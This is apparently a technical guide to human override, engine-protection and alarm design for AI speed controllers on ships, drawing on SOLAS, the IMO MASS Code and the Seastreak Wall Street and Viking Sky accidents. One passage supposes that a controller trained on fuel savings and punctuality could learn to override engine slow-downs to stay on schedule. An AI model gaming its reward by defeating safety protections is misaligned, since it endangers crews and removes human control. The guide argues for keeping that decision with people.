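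Under regulation 31, engineers must be able to control the propulsion machinery locally even if any part of the remote control system fails, because a ship may be days from a repair yard. The failure must also raise an alarm, and the engine normally holds its preset thrust until someone takes local control. Regulation 49 extends the local control requirement to all machinery essential for the safe operation of the ship, and to failures of automatic as well as remote control. Where software coordinates several machines, as HD Hyundai's VesselWise does, the engineers need a working local control for each essential one. The US rule reproduced by CustomsMobile also requires that manual alternative control positions be able to override all remote and automatic ones.

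Regulation 31.4, the rule that applies most directly to a speed controller, says that automatic control systems must in general have a manual override, and that failure of any part of the automatic system must not prevent use of the override. For a speed controller, those parts include the computer, the power supply, the network and the screen. A designer can check compliance by removing each in turn and seeing whether the lever still works. A disengage button on the controller's own touch screen fails this check, so it cannot be the only override. The words "in general" allow exceptions, but there seems to be no good reason for one here.

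### Navigation and machinery in the MASS Code

The MASS Code is more explicit about overriding navigation systems than about overriding machinery. Under section 16.5, people should be able to override an autonomous navigation system from any location where they can control navigation. The override should be simple to operate and independent of the systems it controls, and it should let the person take control immediately.

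Chapter 24, on machinery, has no matching clause. It applies the SOLAS machinery requirements and leaves the rest to the Code's general provisions. Section 8.7 states that the people responsible should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". They also need ample time and enough information to do so, so the design has to account for how long a takeover takes. Under section 10.7, software should let them take control "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption to ongoing operations".

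Section 24.2.7 comes closest to an override clause for machinery. It calls for measures to stop the software or a remote operator from activating machinery while authorised people on board are operating or servicing it. This protects an engineer who already has control but does not cover how an engineer takes control.

These provisions set a weaker standard for machinery than for navigation. SOLAS regulation 31.4 requires the override to be independent, but nothing requires it to be simple. The wording of section 10.7 is also looser than "immediately", so a supplier could argue that a 20-second confirmation sequence minimises disruption.

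A speed controller could count as either navigation or machinery. The Code's navigation chapter covers decisions to alter speed as well as course when avoiding a collision, so software such as HiNAS Control, which does both, clearly belongs there. A controller that only saves fuel looks more like machinery, but the officer needs the lever just as urgently when it is wrong. Designers should therefore build every speed controller's override to the standard of section 16.5, including on crewed ships outside the Code. The extra cost is modest because the lever is already there, and the main work is connecting it so that it does not depend on the software.

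Section 16.5 also affects where the controls go. If an officer can control the ship from the bridge wing, the override has to work from the wing too.

### The *Seastreak Wall Street* and the wrong mode

An override can fail even when every component works. On 9 January 2013, the high-speed ferry *Seastreak Wall Street* struck a pier in Lower Manhattan at about 12 knots, injuring 80 of the 331 people on board, four of them seriously. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found no mechanical failure. According to its report, *Allision of the Passenger Vessel Seastreak Wall Street with Pier 11* (2014), the captain lost control because he did not know which mode the propulsion system was in.

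The owner had replaced the ferry's waterjets with controllable-pitch propellers the year before. In the normal mode, called Combinator, each lever set both engine speed and blade pitch, so pulling it astern reversed the thrust. In Backup mode, the lever set only the engine speed, and the captain had to change the pitch with buttons. If he pulled the lever astern in Backup mode while the blades were still pitched ahead, the engine sped up and drove the ferry forward.

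About 14 minutes before the accident, the captain felt a vibration and switched to Backup to adjust each propeller's pitch separately. He told investigators that he then switched back. Near the pier, he moved from the centre control station to the starboard one, as he usually did for a better view, pressed the button to transfer control and pulled the levers astern. The ferry's speed rose from 9 knots to about 14 in eight seconds, according to tracking data. It hit the pier 40 seconds later.

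In those seconds the captain decided that control must have stayed at the centre station. He went back, pulled the levers there astern, and then returned to starboard. The NTSB concluded that the transfer had succeeded, so he had mistaken a mode problem for a failed transfer.

The panel made this mistake easy. The buttons that showed the mode and the station in command all had the same shape, colour and small red light. Three lights on each side were lit even in normal running. An alarm sounded when the system entered Backup, but after the captain reset it, there was no further audible warning that Backup was still on.

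A different alarm sounded if the levers at the two stations were more than 10% apart during a transfer. It stopped when the levers matched or after about 15 seconds, so the crew could not tell from the silence whether the levers matched. At 12 knots, the ferry covered more than 90 metres in 15 seconds. The captain remembered hearing an alert but could not identify it.

No equipment on board recorded the mode or the pitch, so the NTSB inferred them, and the evidence is strong. From about the time of the vibration, the engine data show more torque at the same revolutions, which is inconsistent with Combinator mode. The investigators ran sea trials in both modes to compare. The rise in speed near the pier also fits Backup mode.

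More training for the captain would probably not have been enough. He had used the system for six months and taught it to the company's other captains, although he rarely used Backup with passengers on board. The NTSB also faulted the company, whose operating manual still described the old propulsion system. When another captain had trouble transferring control about a month after the refit, managers attributed it to haste. The owner had submitted a failure mode and effects analysis of the new control system to the Coast Guard, but no component failed in this accident.

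The NTSB recommended that the Coast Guard set standards for alerts and displays that make the active mode clear. It also asked the manufacturer to add a reminder to new and existing systems that Backup is on.

The ferry had no AI, but a speed controller can cause similar confusion. Before a takeover, the software may have been holding ship speed, engine power or revolutions. If the lever then controls whichever one that was, the same movement will have different effects on different days. The lever should always return to the same mode, preferably the one the crew use for berthing. On the ferry, a control failure would have switched the controls to Backup automatically, and the captain would have had little time to think about how his least familiar mode worked.

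### From the software to the lever

Suppose the software has slowed the sample ship to 64 rpm, while the lever still stands at 80 rpm, where the officer left it. A vessel appears ahead, and the officer presses the disengage button. If the propulsion control system then follows the lever, the order jumps to 80 rpm. Under the cube law, that requires almost twice the power (1.25³ ≈ 1.95), while the officer is trying to avoid the vessel. Even easing the lever back to 75 rpm would speed the ship up.

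A small motor can prevent this by moving the lever to match the software's orders, so the lever is already at 64 rpm when the officer takes hold of it. The officer must be able to move the lever against the motor, in case the motor jams or is still following the software.

Without a motor, the safest rule is for the engine to hold 64 rpm after the software disengages and follow the lever once it calls for that speed or less. An officer who pulls the lever to stop gets an immediate response. One who wants more speed has to bring the lever back to 64 rpm first. That delay could matter if the ship needs a burst of power to turn, so the motor is the better solution.

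The software must lose control as soon as the officer moves the lever, whether or not the positions match. On the ferry, a mismatch of more than 10% blocked the transfer. That makes sense between two control stations, because the person at the first still has a working lever. But if a mismatch blocked a takeover from software, the software the officer had just rejected would keep control of the engine. The system can ignore very small movements, so that a sleeve brushing the lever does not disengage the software. The threshold should still be low, because a failed disengagement could lead to the loss of the ship, while an accidental one wastes a little fuel.

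Officers also need to find the right control position while looking out of the window. The US rule reproduced by CustomsMobile requires each control device to have a detent, a notch the hand can feel, at zero thrust.

The display should continuously show the mode in words, such as "SOFTWARE 76 rpm" or "LEVER 76 rpm", in the same place at every control position. The measured revolutions should appear beside the order, because an officer who sees only the order may assume that the engine is following it. When the NTSB investigated the 2010 accident of another New York ferry, the *Andrew J. Barberi*, the safety issues it listed included undetected loss of propulsion control and the lack of alarms for propeller pitch that differs from the order.

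Once a person has taken over, the software should stay off until someone deliberately switches it on again. Several ordinary events could otherwise bring it back without anyone noticing:

- its computer restarts, or a lost data link returns;
- the traffic clears and the ship is back within the operational design domain;
- the officer happens to return the lever to its earlier position;
- the engineers transfer control from the ECR back to the bridge.

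In the last case, control should return to the lever. When the officer switches the software on, it should start from the current revolutions and show its first intended change before making it.

A manual mode that stays on is also risky, because an officer may forget that the software is off and expect it to slow the ship before the next waypoint. The display therefore has to show manual control as clearly as it shows automatic control.

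A lockout is most obviously needed in port, when an engineer may be inside the engine and an unexpected start could kill them. The engineers should be able to block every remote and automatic command with a physical switch or key at the engine, and whoever is doing the work should keep the key. The IMO Code also calls for crews to be able to isolate systems and verify the isolation before maintenance begins. When the lockout is removed, the speed controller should be off and the order at stop, so that nothing stored from before the work can move the engine.

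Owners who bought the software to save fuel may be tempted to make it harder to switch off, for example by adding a confirmation box, which takes up the officer's time in an emergency. If crews switch the software off too often, the company can instead record each change of mode and control position and discuss the pattern with its captains. With the same record, investigators could have answered the main question about the *Seastreak Wall Street*. The record will be less useful if officers expect blame for every entry and leave the software running to avoid it.

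### When people disagree about who has control

People have to decide how fast the ship should go, because equipment can only determine which lever controls the engine. Suppose the engineers see a bearing getting hot and take control in the ECR to reduce speed, while the officer on the bridge needs power to clear a tanker. The SOLAS transfer rule lets the engineers take control, since transfers happen at their end, but it doesn't give them authority to choose the ship's speed.

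The engineers should therefore tell the bridge what the engine can stand and carry out the bridge's orders. If they still disagree, the master decides. Cancelling the engine's automatic protection is a separate decision. SOLAS requires two independent means of sending orders from the bridge to the position where engineers normally control the engine, one of them a telegraph that displays both the order and the response. A ship with an unattended machinery space must also have a voice link between the bridge, the engineers' control position and their accommodation.

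Disagreement about which position has control is more dangerous, because both sides may act on a wrong belief. The propulsion control system should have a single selector, and every indicator should show the selector's actual state. An indicator that lights up when someone presses a button shows only that they asked for control. People should also confirm the change aloud. The NTSB noted that the ferry company's procedures did not require the captain to confirm a transfer with the mate. After the accident, the company generally required a second qualified person on the bridge during an approach at speed until the captain had confirmed the transfer close to the dock.

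A remote operations centre adds a third party, who may be in another country. Under section 18.2.5 of the IMO Code, control should be possible from only one location at a time. Both the ship and the centre should show clearly which location has control, and the ship should not lose control during a transfer. Unlike SOLAS, the section does not specify which location may make the transfer, so the owner has to settle this in the concept of operations.

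The crew should be able to take control without waiting for the centre to release it, because the release would never arrive if the data link had failed, and the centre itself might be the problem. If the centre's security is compromised, the Code calls for a separate means of shutting off its communications and control, after which people on the ship may take over. The rules on command also support this, since they allow only one master to be responsible for the ship at a time and say the master should be on board if anyone else is. When an emergency alarm is active, the master and other designated operators should be able to take control and keep it until the emergency is over.

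An office that only sends speed plans has less control over the ship than a remote operations centre, but it can still accidentally undo a captain's decision. A new plan that arrives after the captain disengages the software should not switch the software back on. The plan should stay on the display until the captain accepts it.

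## Deciding when engine protection may be overridden

An officer who has taken control from the software can still lose the engine to an automatic shutdown. If the lubricating oil pressure collapses, the shutdown saves the bearings. This is nearly always right in open water, where the ship can drift while the engineers restore the oil supply. But if the ship is half a mile upwind of rocks in a gale, the same shutdown could wreck it and kill the people on board. A protection override lets a person weigh the danger of the ship's position, which the safety system does not measure, against the risk of destroying the engine.

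### From alarm to shutdown

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) lists the faults that must trigger an alarm, a slow-down or a shutdown on ships with unattended machinery spaces. For a slow-speed engine, IACS's *Alarms, remote indications and safeguards for main reciprocating I.C. engines* (2013) requires all three when oil pressure at the main bearings falls. The alarm sounds and a standby pump starts. If the pressure keeps falling, the safety system reduces the engine's load and then stops it. IACS has since revised the document, so designers should check the latest version.

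The shutdown has its own oil pressure sensor, so engineers can compare its reading with the alarm sensor's before deciding whether pressure has really been lost. If the shutdown sensor shows no pressure but the alarm sensor and the gauge on the engine show normal pressure, the shutdown sensor is probably at fault.

IACS leaves the pressure settings and delays to the engine maker. The generator engines on the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, for example, stopped after four seconds of critically low oil pressure. The delay was meant to keep brief, typically harmless dips from stopping the engines. Overspeed allows less delay. If the maker set the shutdown at 110% of rated speed, the sample ship's engine, rated at 95 rpm, would stop at about 105 rpm.

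Many faults lead only to a slow-down. When the cylinder cooling water gets too hot, for example, reducing the load reduces the heat, and the ship keeps some thrust while the engineers look for the cause. The US rule on safety controls, *46 C.F.R. §§ 62.25-15* (2024), forbids an automatic shutdown where limiting the machinery would be a safe alternative and stopping it would leave the ship without propulsion.

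A controller that holds ship speed would respond to a slow-down by ordering more revolutions, and the engine could speed up to the higher order as soon as the fault cleared. The sample operational design domain therefore rules out running the software during a slow-down. After a shutdown, IACS forbids automatic restarting and requires a manual reset, such as moving the lever through "stop". A zero order from the software must not count as that reset.

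### What SOLAS allows a person to cancel

Regulation 52 of SOLAS chapter II-1 permits automatic shutdown of the propulsion system only for faults that could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion. It does not require a ship to have a protection override. If there is one, the design must prevent anyone from operating it by accident, and a visible indicator must show when it is on. The Iranian Classification Society's rules for drilling units use almost the same wording. IACS also requires an alarm when someone uses the override, and it applies the same precautions to slow-down overrides. Without these reminders, the crew might leave an override on after the emergency, and the engine would be unprotected when the next fault occurred.

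For ships built since July 2004, Regulation 31.2.10 requires the automation to warn the officer of the watch of an imminent slow-down or shutdown early enough for the officer to assess the ship's situation. The automation must also give the officer an opportunity to intervene, unless intervention would soon lead to total failure of the engine or propulsion equipment. The regulation gives overspeed as an example.

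This exception is the basis for dividing shutdowns into cancellable and non-cancellable ones. The automatic actions in the table come from the IACS list for slow-speed engines, and the last column applies the SOLAS test to each fault.

| Fault | Automatic action, with an alarm | Should a person be able to cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overspeed | Shutdown | No. The engine could destroy itself within seconds |
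| Low oil pressure at the main bearings | Standby pump, slow-down, shutdown | The slow-down, yes. The shutdown only if other readings show that oil is still reaching the bearings |
| Hot thrust bearing, which passes the propeller's push to the hull | Slow-down, shutdown | Yes. Damage usually takes longer, and a lower load slows it |
| Hot cylinder cooling water | Slow-down | Yes. The engine heats up gradually |
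| Oil mist in the crankcase | Slow-down | Only with everyone clear of the engine, because the mist can explode |

Ships differ in which engine protections may be overridden, especially for low oil pressure, so the crew need a list for their own engine. Requirements also differ by engine type. For example, IACS requires medium-speed engines to shut down for oil mist. It gives no reason for treating engine types differently, but ships with medium-speed engines more often have several of them, so stopping one loses less thrust.

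SOLAS does not specify a minimum warning time. Four seconds is far too short to check the radar and the chart, so a useful warning has to come earlier, from the falling pressure or the slow-down. For a cancellable shutdown, the bridge display should show the fault and count down the time left. According to British Marine, a trade association, IMO is working on a revision of the propulsion and steering rules in the same part of SOLAS, so the requirements may change.

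### The *Viking Sky* blackout

On 23 March 2019 *Viking Sky* lost all propulsion and steering in a storm off Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast, with 1,374 people on board. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) led the investigation and published its final account as *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024).

Four diesel generators supplied the ship's two electric propeller motors. One of the two larger generators, number 3, was out of service with a broken turbocharger. The rules for passenger ships require enough spare power to get back to port after losing an engine room to fire or flooding. Without generator 3, the ship no longer met them, and NSIA concluded that she should not have left Tromsø.

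When the ship began crossing Hustadvika at 12:30, the wind averaged 30 metres per second, with gusts to 41. By the time of the blackout, it had eased to 24 metres per second. The deck log recorded waves of 4 to 6 metres, while Norway's meteorological institute gave a significant wave height of 8 to 9 metres. The ship was handling the conditions well. At the first shutdown, it was rolling about 10 degrees and pitching about 1 degree, far less than the 22.5 degrees of roll and 7.5 degrees of pitch at which SOLAS requires the machinery to keep working.

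The oil tanks under the engines were low. That morning the crew had measured 3.1 cubic metres of oil for generator 1 and 3.0 each for generators 2 and 4. At the ship's delivery in 2017, they had held 5.3, 6.8 and 6.2, though some of the difference was oil circulating in running engines. Cruise Industry News' *Viking Sky Report* (2019) gives the investigators' interim finding that the tanks were 28 to 40% full, when the engine maker recommended 68 to 70%. As the ship rolled and pitched, the oil moved away from the suction pipes and the pumps drew in air.

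| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:02 to 09:04 | Four low-level alarms sound for generator 4's oil tank. The engineers acknowledge them and add no oil |
| 13:17 | The crew log the heavy-weather checklist as complete, including an item on oil levels |
| 13:37 | Generator 4's oil pressure drops, and the system reduces its load. The alarm clears within a minute |
| 13:45 | Generator 4 shuts down, and generator 2 follows a few seconds later |
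| 13:56 | The engineers restart generator 2 |
| 13:58 | Generators 1 and 2 shut down, and the ship blacks out |
| 14:00 | The captain sends a Mayday. The crew drop both anchors, which do not hold |
| 14:12 | The engineers start pumping oil into the tanks |
| 14:22 | They reconnect generator 2 |
| 14:27 | The ship, drawing 6.5 metres, drifts over a rock charted at 10 metres |
| 14:31 | The port propeller motor starts |
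| 14:37 | Both motors are running, with enough power for 1 to 5 knots |

At 14:37, the ship was within her own length (about 230 metres) of the rocks, 39 minutes after the blackout. At her average drift speed of 4 knots, she would have covered that distance in less than two minutes. The first helicopter arrived at 15:03 and the first tug at about 17:05. Helicopters evacuated 460 passengers before the ship reached port the next day. Nineteen passengers were injured, one seriously.

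Low oil levels were a long-standing problem. Neither the shipyard nor the management company had given the crew a minimum level for rough seas. The engineers had lost confidence in the remote level gauges, which had just shown 1.9 cubic metres in generator 4's tank when a measuring tape showed 3.0. The gauges triggered the alarms, so the crew stopped believing the alarms too. Someone had also lowered the alarm settings since delivery, which any engineer could do without leaving a record. After the blackout, the engineers had to find the cause among about 1,000 new alarms, and they had never practised recovery without a standby generator.

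The cargo ship *El Faro*, which sank in a hurricane in 2015, killing all 33 people on board, is a clear precedent. Wind made the ship list, the oil pump most likely drew in air, and the propulsion plant shut down. On that ship, too, the company had given the engineers no guidance on raising the oil level before heavy weather.

NSIA made 14 recommendations. In several, it asked the shipyard, the ship's managers, the classification society Lloyd's Register and the Norwegian Maritime Authority to correct the design of the tanks, which it found too shallow to comply with SOLAS, or restrict how the ships operate. It also called for reliable level gauges, a review of the ship's alarm system, and an IMO standard for engine-room alarms. IMO delegates have since discussed such standards, according to Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards*. NSIA also wants voyage data recorders to capture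 sound in the engine control room, because it could not fully establish why the engineers took 14 minutes to start pumping oil.

The shipyard disputes the finding on the tanks and argues that a cruise ship of this size would never roll and pitch as far as SOLAS assumes. In *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*, the Norwegian Maritime Authority's director general accepts that several findings need action but says the authority does not endorse all the conclusions and recommendations. The design dispute matters less to the cause of this blackout, because the ship's motion was well within the SOLAS angles. In a simulation of that motion with the tank filled to the engine maker's highest recommended level, the suction pipe stayed under at least 20 centimetres of oil.

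### Would an override have saved the power?

None of NSIA's recommendations concerns a protection override. One argument for an override is that the oil pressure fell and recovered as the ship moved. At 13:37, generator 4 recovered by itself within a minute. A longer delay before shutdown, or a cancelled shutdown, might have kept the engines running through some of the later dips.

However, the crew could not have decided this at the time. With a four-second delay, the engines stopped at 13:45 before anyone could have judged the situation, and the alarms giving the cause appeared about eight seconds later. An override could have helped only if someone had switched it on beforehand, which would have left the engines unprotected in a storm with too little oil.

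The engines might not have lasted long in that condition. Their maker, MAN, told NSIA that even briefly exposing the suction pipe to air can cause a pressure drop that leads to severe damage. Generator 2 later restored propulsion. If the crew had run it without oil until it failed at 13:58, they would have had only the two smaller generators to restart, and they did not reconnect either until after 15:20. The safety system caused the blackout by shutting the engines down, but it also left the crew with engines that could run again once they had oil.

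An override was therefore probably the wrong remedy, at least for the first two shutdowns, when generator 1 was still running. The last shutdown is harder to judge, because by then the ship had no other source of propulsion, and nobody knows how many minutes the engine would have kept running with its protection overridden.

Adding oil would have been a much better remedy, but the transfer pump could move only 10 cubic metres an hour. In the ten minutes before generator 2 came back, it can have delivered at most about 1.7 cubic metres. If the engineers had started pumping at the first shutdown, they could have added about 2.2 cubic metres before the blackout. The crew eventually added 10.8 cubic metres to the three tanks. Pumping that much takes little more than an hour, and the first low-level alarm that morning came almost nine hours before an engine stopped.

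Later that afternoon, the crew left another protection system on and still kept most of the ship's thrust. When the propellers rose out of the water, the motors sped up and their overspeed protection tripped. The chief engineer controlled the motors by hand to prevent trips, and an electrician stood by to quickly reset any that occurred.

### Minutes to damage and minutes to grounding

Before cancelling a shutdown, the master and the chief engineer need answers to these questions:

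1. Could the engine injure someone if it keeps running? If there is oil mist or fire, people have to get clear first.
2. Is the fault real? The engineers compare the shutdown sensor with the other sensor and the local gauge.
3. How long until the ship hits something if the thrust stops now? The bridge works this out from the distance and the drift, and counts on anchors or tugs only if they are likely to hold her.
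4. How long would a restart take if the engine stops undamaged?
5. How many minutes of thrust would take the ship to a safe position?
6. How long will the engine run with its protection cancelled, at the lowest load that still gives enough thrust?

Cancelling the shutdown makes sense when both of these are true:

time to restart > time to grounding

time the engine will last > time for which the ship needs thrust

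Suppose the sample ship is half a nautical mile from rocks, and without thrust the wind would push it onto them at 2 knots, which would take 15 minutes. The thrust bearing overheats, and the bridge display starts counting down to a shutdown. The chief engineer thinks the bearing would need at least 30 minutes to cool before a restart, but might last another 10 minutes at low load. To clear a headland, the ship has to cover half a nautical mile at about 8 knots, which takes just under four minutes.

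| | Hot bearing, half a mile off | Hot bearing, 3 miles off | Oil pressure gone, half a mile off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to grounding | 15 | 90 | 15 |
| Minutes to restart | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Minutes of thrust needed | 4 | None yet | 4 |
| Minutes the engine will last | 10 | 10 | Less than 1 |
| Decision | Cancel the shutdown | Let the engine stop | Let the engine stop, and anchor |

In the first case, the crew cancel the shutdown and reduce to 57 rpm, just above the barred range. Under the cube law, that takes about 36% of the power needed at 80 rpm, though wind and waves would raise the figure. Once the ship is past the headland and has room to drift, they stop the engine and let the bearing cool. The chief engineer's 10 minutes is a guess, so it is sensible to halve it, which still leaves enough time but with little to spare.

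If the ship is three miles off, the engine can stop, cool and restart with an hour to spare. In the last case, cancelling the shutdown would gain less than a minute of thrust and might leave the crew unable to restart the engine. It could still be justified if that thrust were enough to turn the ship away from the rocks and onto sand. The master also has to allow for a stronger wind, which would shorten the time available. At a drift of 4 knots, the ship would have only seven and a half minutes.

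The master decides whether to override engine protection, using the chief engineer's estimates, but neither may be on the bridge when a shutdown countdown starts. Before entering confined waters, they should therefore agree which shutdowns the officer of the watch may cancel alone, and have an engineer in the engine control room for that part of the passage. Once the ship is safe, the engineers remove the override, record how long it was on and inspect the engine before using it at normal load.

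### Should an AI speed controller ever cancel protection?

Speed is one argument for letting the software decide. A person cannot weigh up a shutdown in four seconds, but software with access to the chart, the wind and the engine readings could continuously update its estimate of the minutes left before grounding. At night on a ship with an unattended engine room, one officer may have to deal with both the shutdown and the traffic. The software might also combine information that people keep separate. On *Viking Sky*, the main record of the ship's rolling came from a fuel-efficiency system, which nobody used to judge the oil supply. On a ship with no crew, a remote operator might lose the data link at the same moment as the engine.

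However, the software's calculation depends on accurate data. On *Viking Sky*, the gauge readings differed from the tape measurements by more than a cubic metre, and a controller would have had only the gauges. The speed controller may itself have caused the trouble by holding the speed too high because of a faulty reading. If it could also cancel the shutdown, the safety system would no longer be independent of it. An attacker who got into the controller could then remove the engine's protection.

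Training a model to make this decision would also be difficult. Real cases in which cancelling a shutdown saved a ship are rare, so the model would depend largely on simulations. A model rewarded for fuel savings and punctuality could learn to override slow-downs to stay on schedule. A wrongly cancelled shutdown can destroy an engine before anyone notices the mistake, whereas mistakes in ordinary speed orders usually just waste fuel.

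The rules also suggest that a person should make this decision, since Regulation 31.2.10 gives the officer of the watch the opportunity to intervene. A cover over a button can stop an officer from pressing it by accident, but it can't stop software from sending a wrong command.

On a ship with a crew, the speed controller should have no connection that lets it cancel or delay an engine slow-down or shutdown. It could still help by showing the minutes to grounding beside the shutdown countdown, or by warning the officer that the oil pressure has started to dip with each roll. If the maker's four-second delay stops engines unnecessarily, the maker can change the delay or compare more sensors, and engineers can test either change completely.

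Whether to allow overrides is harder to decide for a ship with nobody on board, because refusing every override means that some shutdowns will put the ship aground. If designers want an automatic override for such a ship, it should be a fixed rule in separate equipment, limited to named faults and a set number of minutes. Spare propulsion would be better, because the ship could then lose one engine without having to risk running it with its protection overridden.

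## Assigning alarm priorities

A shutdown countdown helps only if the officer notices it among everything else on the bridge display, and a speed controller adds its own messages. If the supplier classes every message as an alarm, the officer has to work out each time whether the engine is about to stop or a new speed plan has arrived.

### Four levels of urgency

IMO calls every announcement of an abnormal condition an alert and sorts alerts into four priorities. The table follows IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010), resolution MSC.302(87), which covers how bridge equipment presents alerts. This approach is known as Bridge Alert Management (BAM).

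| Priority | What it means | How it looks and sounds | If nobody acknowledges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life, or to the ship and its machinery. Someone must act at once | The Code on Alerts and Indicators governs this | The same Code governs this |
| Alarm | The bridge team must look and act immediately to keep the ship safe | Flashing message and continuing sound | The sound continues. If someone silences it, it restarts after 30 seconds |
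| Warning | The condition is not yet hazardous but may become so | Flashing message and a brief sound | It repeats, or becomes an alarm, within five minutes |
| Caution | Something is out of the ordinary, and the officer should know | Steady message | It needs no acknowledgement and disappears when the condition ends |

For a designer, the main difference between an alarm and a warning is how long an officer may fail to notice it. A warning sounds briefly and may then stay silent for up to five minutes, so a condition that cannot wait that long has to be an alarm. At 14 knots, the sample ship covers almost 1.2 nautical miles in five minutes.

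Silencing an alert stops the noise temporarily. Acknowledging it tells the system that someone has noticed, and the flashing message turns steady until the condition ends. Under BAM, an officer can silence every alert at the central display with one action but must acknowledge alarms and warnings one at a time, which makes it harder to dismiss one unread.

BAM also divides alerts by where someone can deal with them. For category A alerts, such as a danger of collision, the officer needs the radar or chart display to judge the situation. For category B alerts, the central alert display gives enough information. Someone in the engine room has to deal with category C alerts, which include certain engine alerts, so the officer can see and silence them but not acknowledge them. If nobody in the engine room acknowledges a category C alarm, it sounds again on the bridge.

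### The 2025 Code on Alerts and Indicators

The Code on Alerts and Indicators gives designers general guidance on the type, location and priority of the alerts that SOLAS and other IMO instruments require. The IMO Assembly adopted the current edition, resolution A.1204(34), at its session of 24 November to 3 December 2025, replacing the 2009 edition, resolution A.1021(26).

The revision was mostly an update. IACS's *Proposal to transfer the output Review of the 2009 Code on Alerts* (2024) points out that IMO had since amended many of the instruments the Code referred to and introduced new ones. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) gives the same reason and adds that the new edition should remove contradictions, ambiguities and unnecessary repetition. Neither proposal mentions a new ranking of alerts.

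IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009* (2009) defines a warning as a condition "requiring no immediate attention or action". But under BAM, which IMO adopted five months later, a warning requires immediate attention for precautionary reasons. The practical reading is that the officer should look promptly but need not act at once. Designers should check that reading against the definition in the 2025 edition. A supplier whose alert list still cites A.1021(26) needs to review the list.

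The Code's 2009 list of emergency alarms, reproduced by Overheid.nl, begins with the general emergency alarm, which summons everyone on board. A speed controller should not be able to sound this alarm. If a propulsion failure endangers the ship, the master decides whether to sound it.

### When the engine control room is empty

For ships with unattended machinery spaces, Regulation 51 of SOLAS chapter II-1 requires the alarm system to be connected to the engineers' public rooms and, through a selector switch, to at least one of their cabins, normally the duty engineer's. If the officer of the watch needs to act or pay attention, the alarm must also sound and show on the bridge.

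If nobody attends to the alarm locally within a limited time, the system sets off the engineers' alarm, which is audible throughout their accommodation. SOLAS does not specify this time limit. A limit shorter than the walk from the duty engineer's cabin to the ECR would wake all the engineers every time, while a long one would delay help when the duty engineer is asleep, ill or hurt.

Suppose the cylinder cooling water overheats at 02:10, and the owner has set a four-minute limit for responding to the alarm. The alarm sounds in the duty engineer's cabin and on the bridge. If the duty engineer sleeps through it, the engineers' alarm wakes the others at 02:14. One of them has to dress and go below, and might first look at the readings at about 02:20. Meanwhile, the officer on the bridge knows that the engine has a fault and can reduce speed.

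This delay affects who should receive an alert. If the ship needs a response within ten minutes, it has to be one the officer on the bridge can carry out alone. The alarm should still call the engineer, but the design cannot depend on the engineer arriving in time.

Regulation 51 also requires the alarm system to show several faults at once, and accepting one alarm must not block another. The system needs a standby power supply that takes over automatically, and it must raise an alarm when the normal supply fails. A speed controller that shows its alerts only on its own screen would lack these protections, so its alerts should also go through the ship's alarm system.

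### Ranking an alert step by step

IEC 62682 is an international standard for managing alarms in process industries such as oil refining. It treats an alarm as a signal that something is abnormal and that the operator has to respond in time. If the operator has nothing to do, the message belongs in a log or on an ordinary display. Many maritime cautions would not qualify as alarms under this standard.

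The standard covers the whole life of an alarm system, from first design to regular checks in service. During the alarm rationalisation stage, a group reviews each proposed alarm and records why it should exist. For a speed controller, the group should include a deck officer, an engineer and someone from the supplier who knows how the software fails.

One example is an alert that the sample ship will reach the depth limit of its operational design domain (ODD) in 15 minutes. The ship draws 10 metres, and the controller may run only if the water will stay at least 50 metres deep for the next hour.

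1. **Cause.** The route leads over a bank with less than 50 metres of water. The charted depth could also be wrong, or someone may have entered the wrong draught.
2. **Consequence if ignored.** The software disengages at the limit and the engine holds 80 rpm. An hour later the ship reaches the bank at 14 knots, possibly with an officer who expects the software to slow down.
3. **Required response.** The officer checks the chart, takes the lever and chooses a speed for the bank.
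4. **Time available.** The ship is 75 minutes from the bank. If the engine needs 20 minutes to come down gently from sea speed, the officer has 55 minutes in which to start.
5. **Priority.** The consequence could be a grounding, but the officer has plenty of time, so this is a warning.

In the second step, the group ranks the harm to the ship rather than the seriousness of the fault. For example, a crash of the computer that runs the model is a major failure from its supplier's point of view, but the crash may do the ship little harm if the engine then holds its revolutions and the officer has a working lever.

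Reviewers who rank alerts one at a time tend to shift their standards as they go, so it helps to agree on a priority grid first. This one is an example and leaves out emergency alarms because IMO's Code lists them.

| Worst likely consequence | Less than 10 minutes to respond | 10 to 60 minutes | More than an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, grounding, injury or loss of propulsion | Alarm | Warning | Warning |
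| Engine damage, or loss of a backup | Alarm | Warning | Caution |
| Wasted fuel or a late arrival | Caution | Caution | Caution |

The ten-minute boundary is based on how often warnings repeat. An officer who misses the first sound may hear nothing more for five minutes, and then needs time to understand the problem and act. Rules can also set a minimum priority. For example, SOLAS requires an alarm when the remote control system fails, regardless of the priority assigned by the grid.

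### Eight alerts for a speed controller

The table applies the grid to the sample ship on passage at night, with one officer on the bridge and the duty engineer in bed. It assumes the controller responds to bad speed data by holding the revolutions steady and prompting the officer to take over.

| Alert | If nobody responds | Response | Priority | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New speed plan waiting | The ship follows the old plan and may burn more fuel | Accept or refuse the plan | Caution | Officer |
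| Speed log signal lost, revolutions held | Nobody is adjusting the speed | Take the lever | Warning | Officer; engineers see it in the morning |
| Log and satellite speeds disagree, revolutions held | Nobody is adjusting the speed | Take the lever, then compare the difference with the expected current | Warning | Officer |
| ODD limit in 15 minutes | The software disengages when the officer may not be ready | Take the lever before the limit | Warning | Officer |
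| Engine not following the order | A fault in the engine or governor may get worse | Reduce speed and call the engineer | Alarm | Duty engineer and officer |
| Software has disengaged itself | The ship may need a speed change that nobody is going to make | Take the lever | Alarm | Officer |
| Handover failed, software still in control | The officer cannot slow the ship with the lever | Emergency stop if danger is close; otherwise control from the ECR | Alarm | Officer, duty engineer and master |
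| No fallback mode available | Nobody can control the engine's speed from the bridge or the ECR | Emergency stop or local control; prepare to anchor | Alarm | Officer, all engineers and master |

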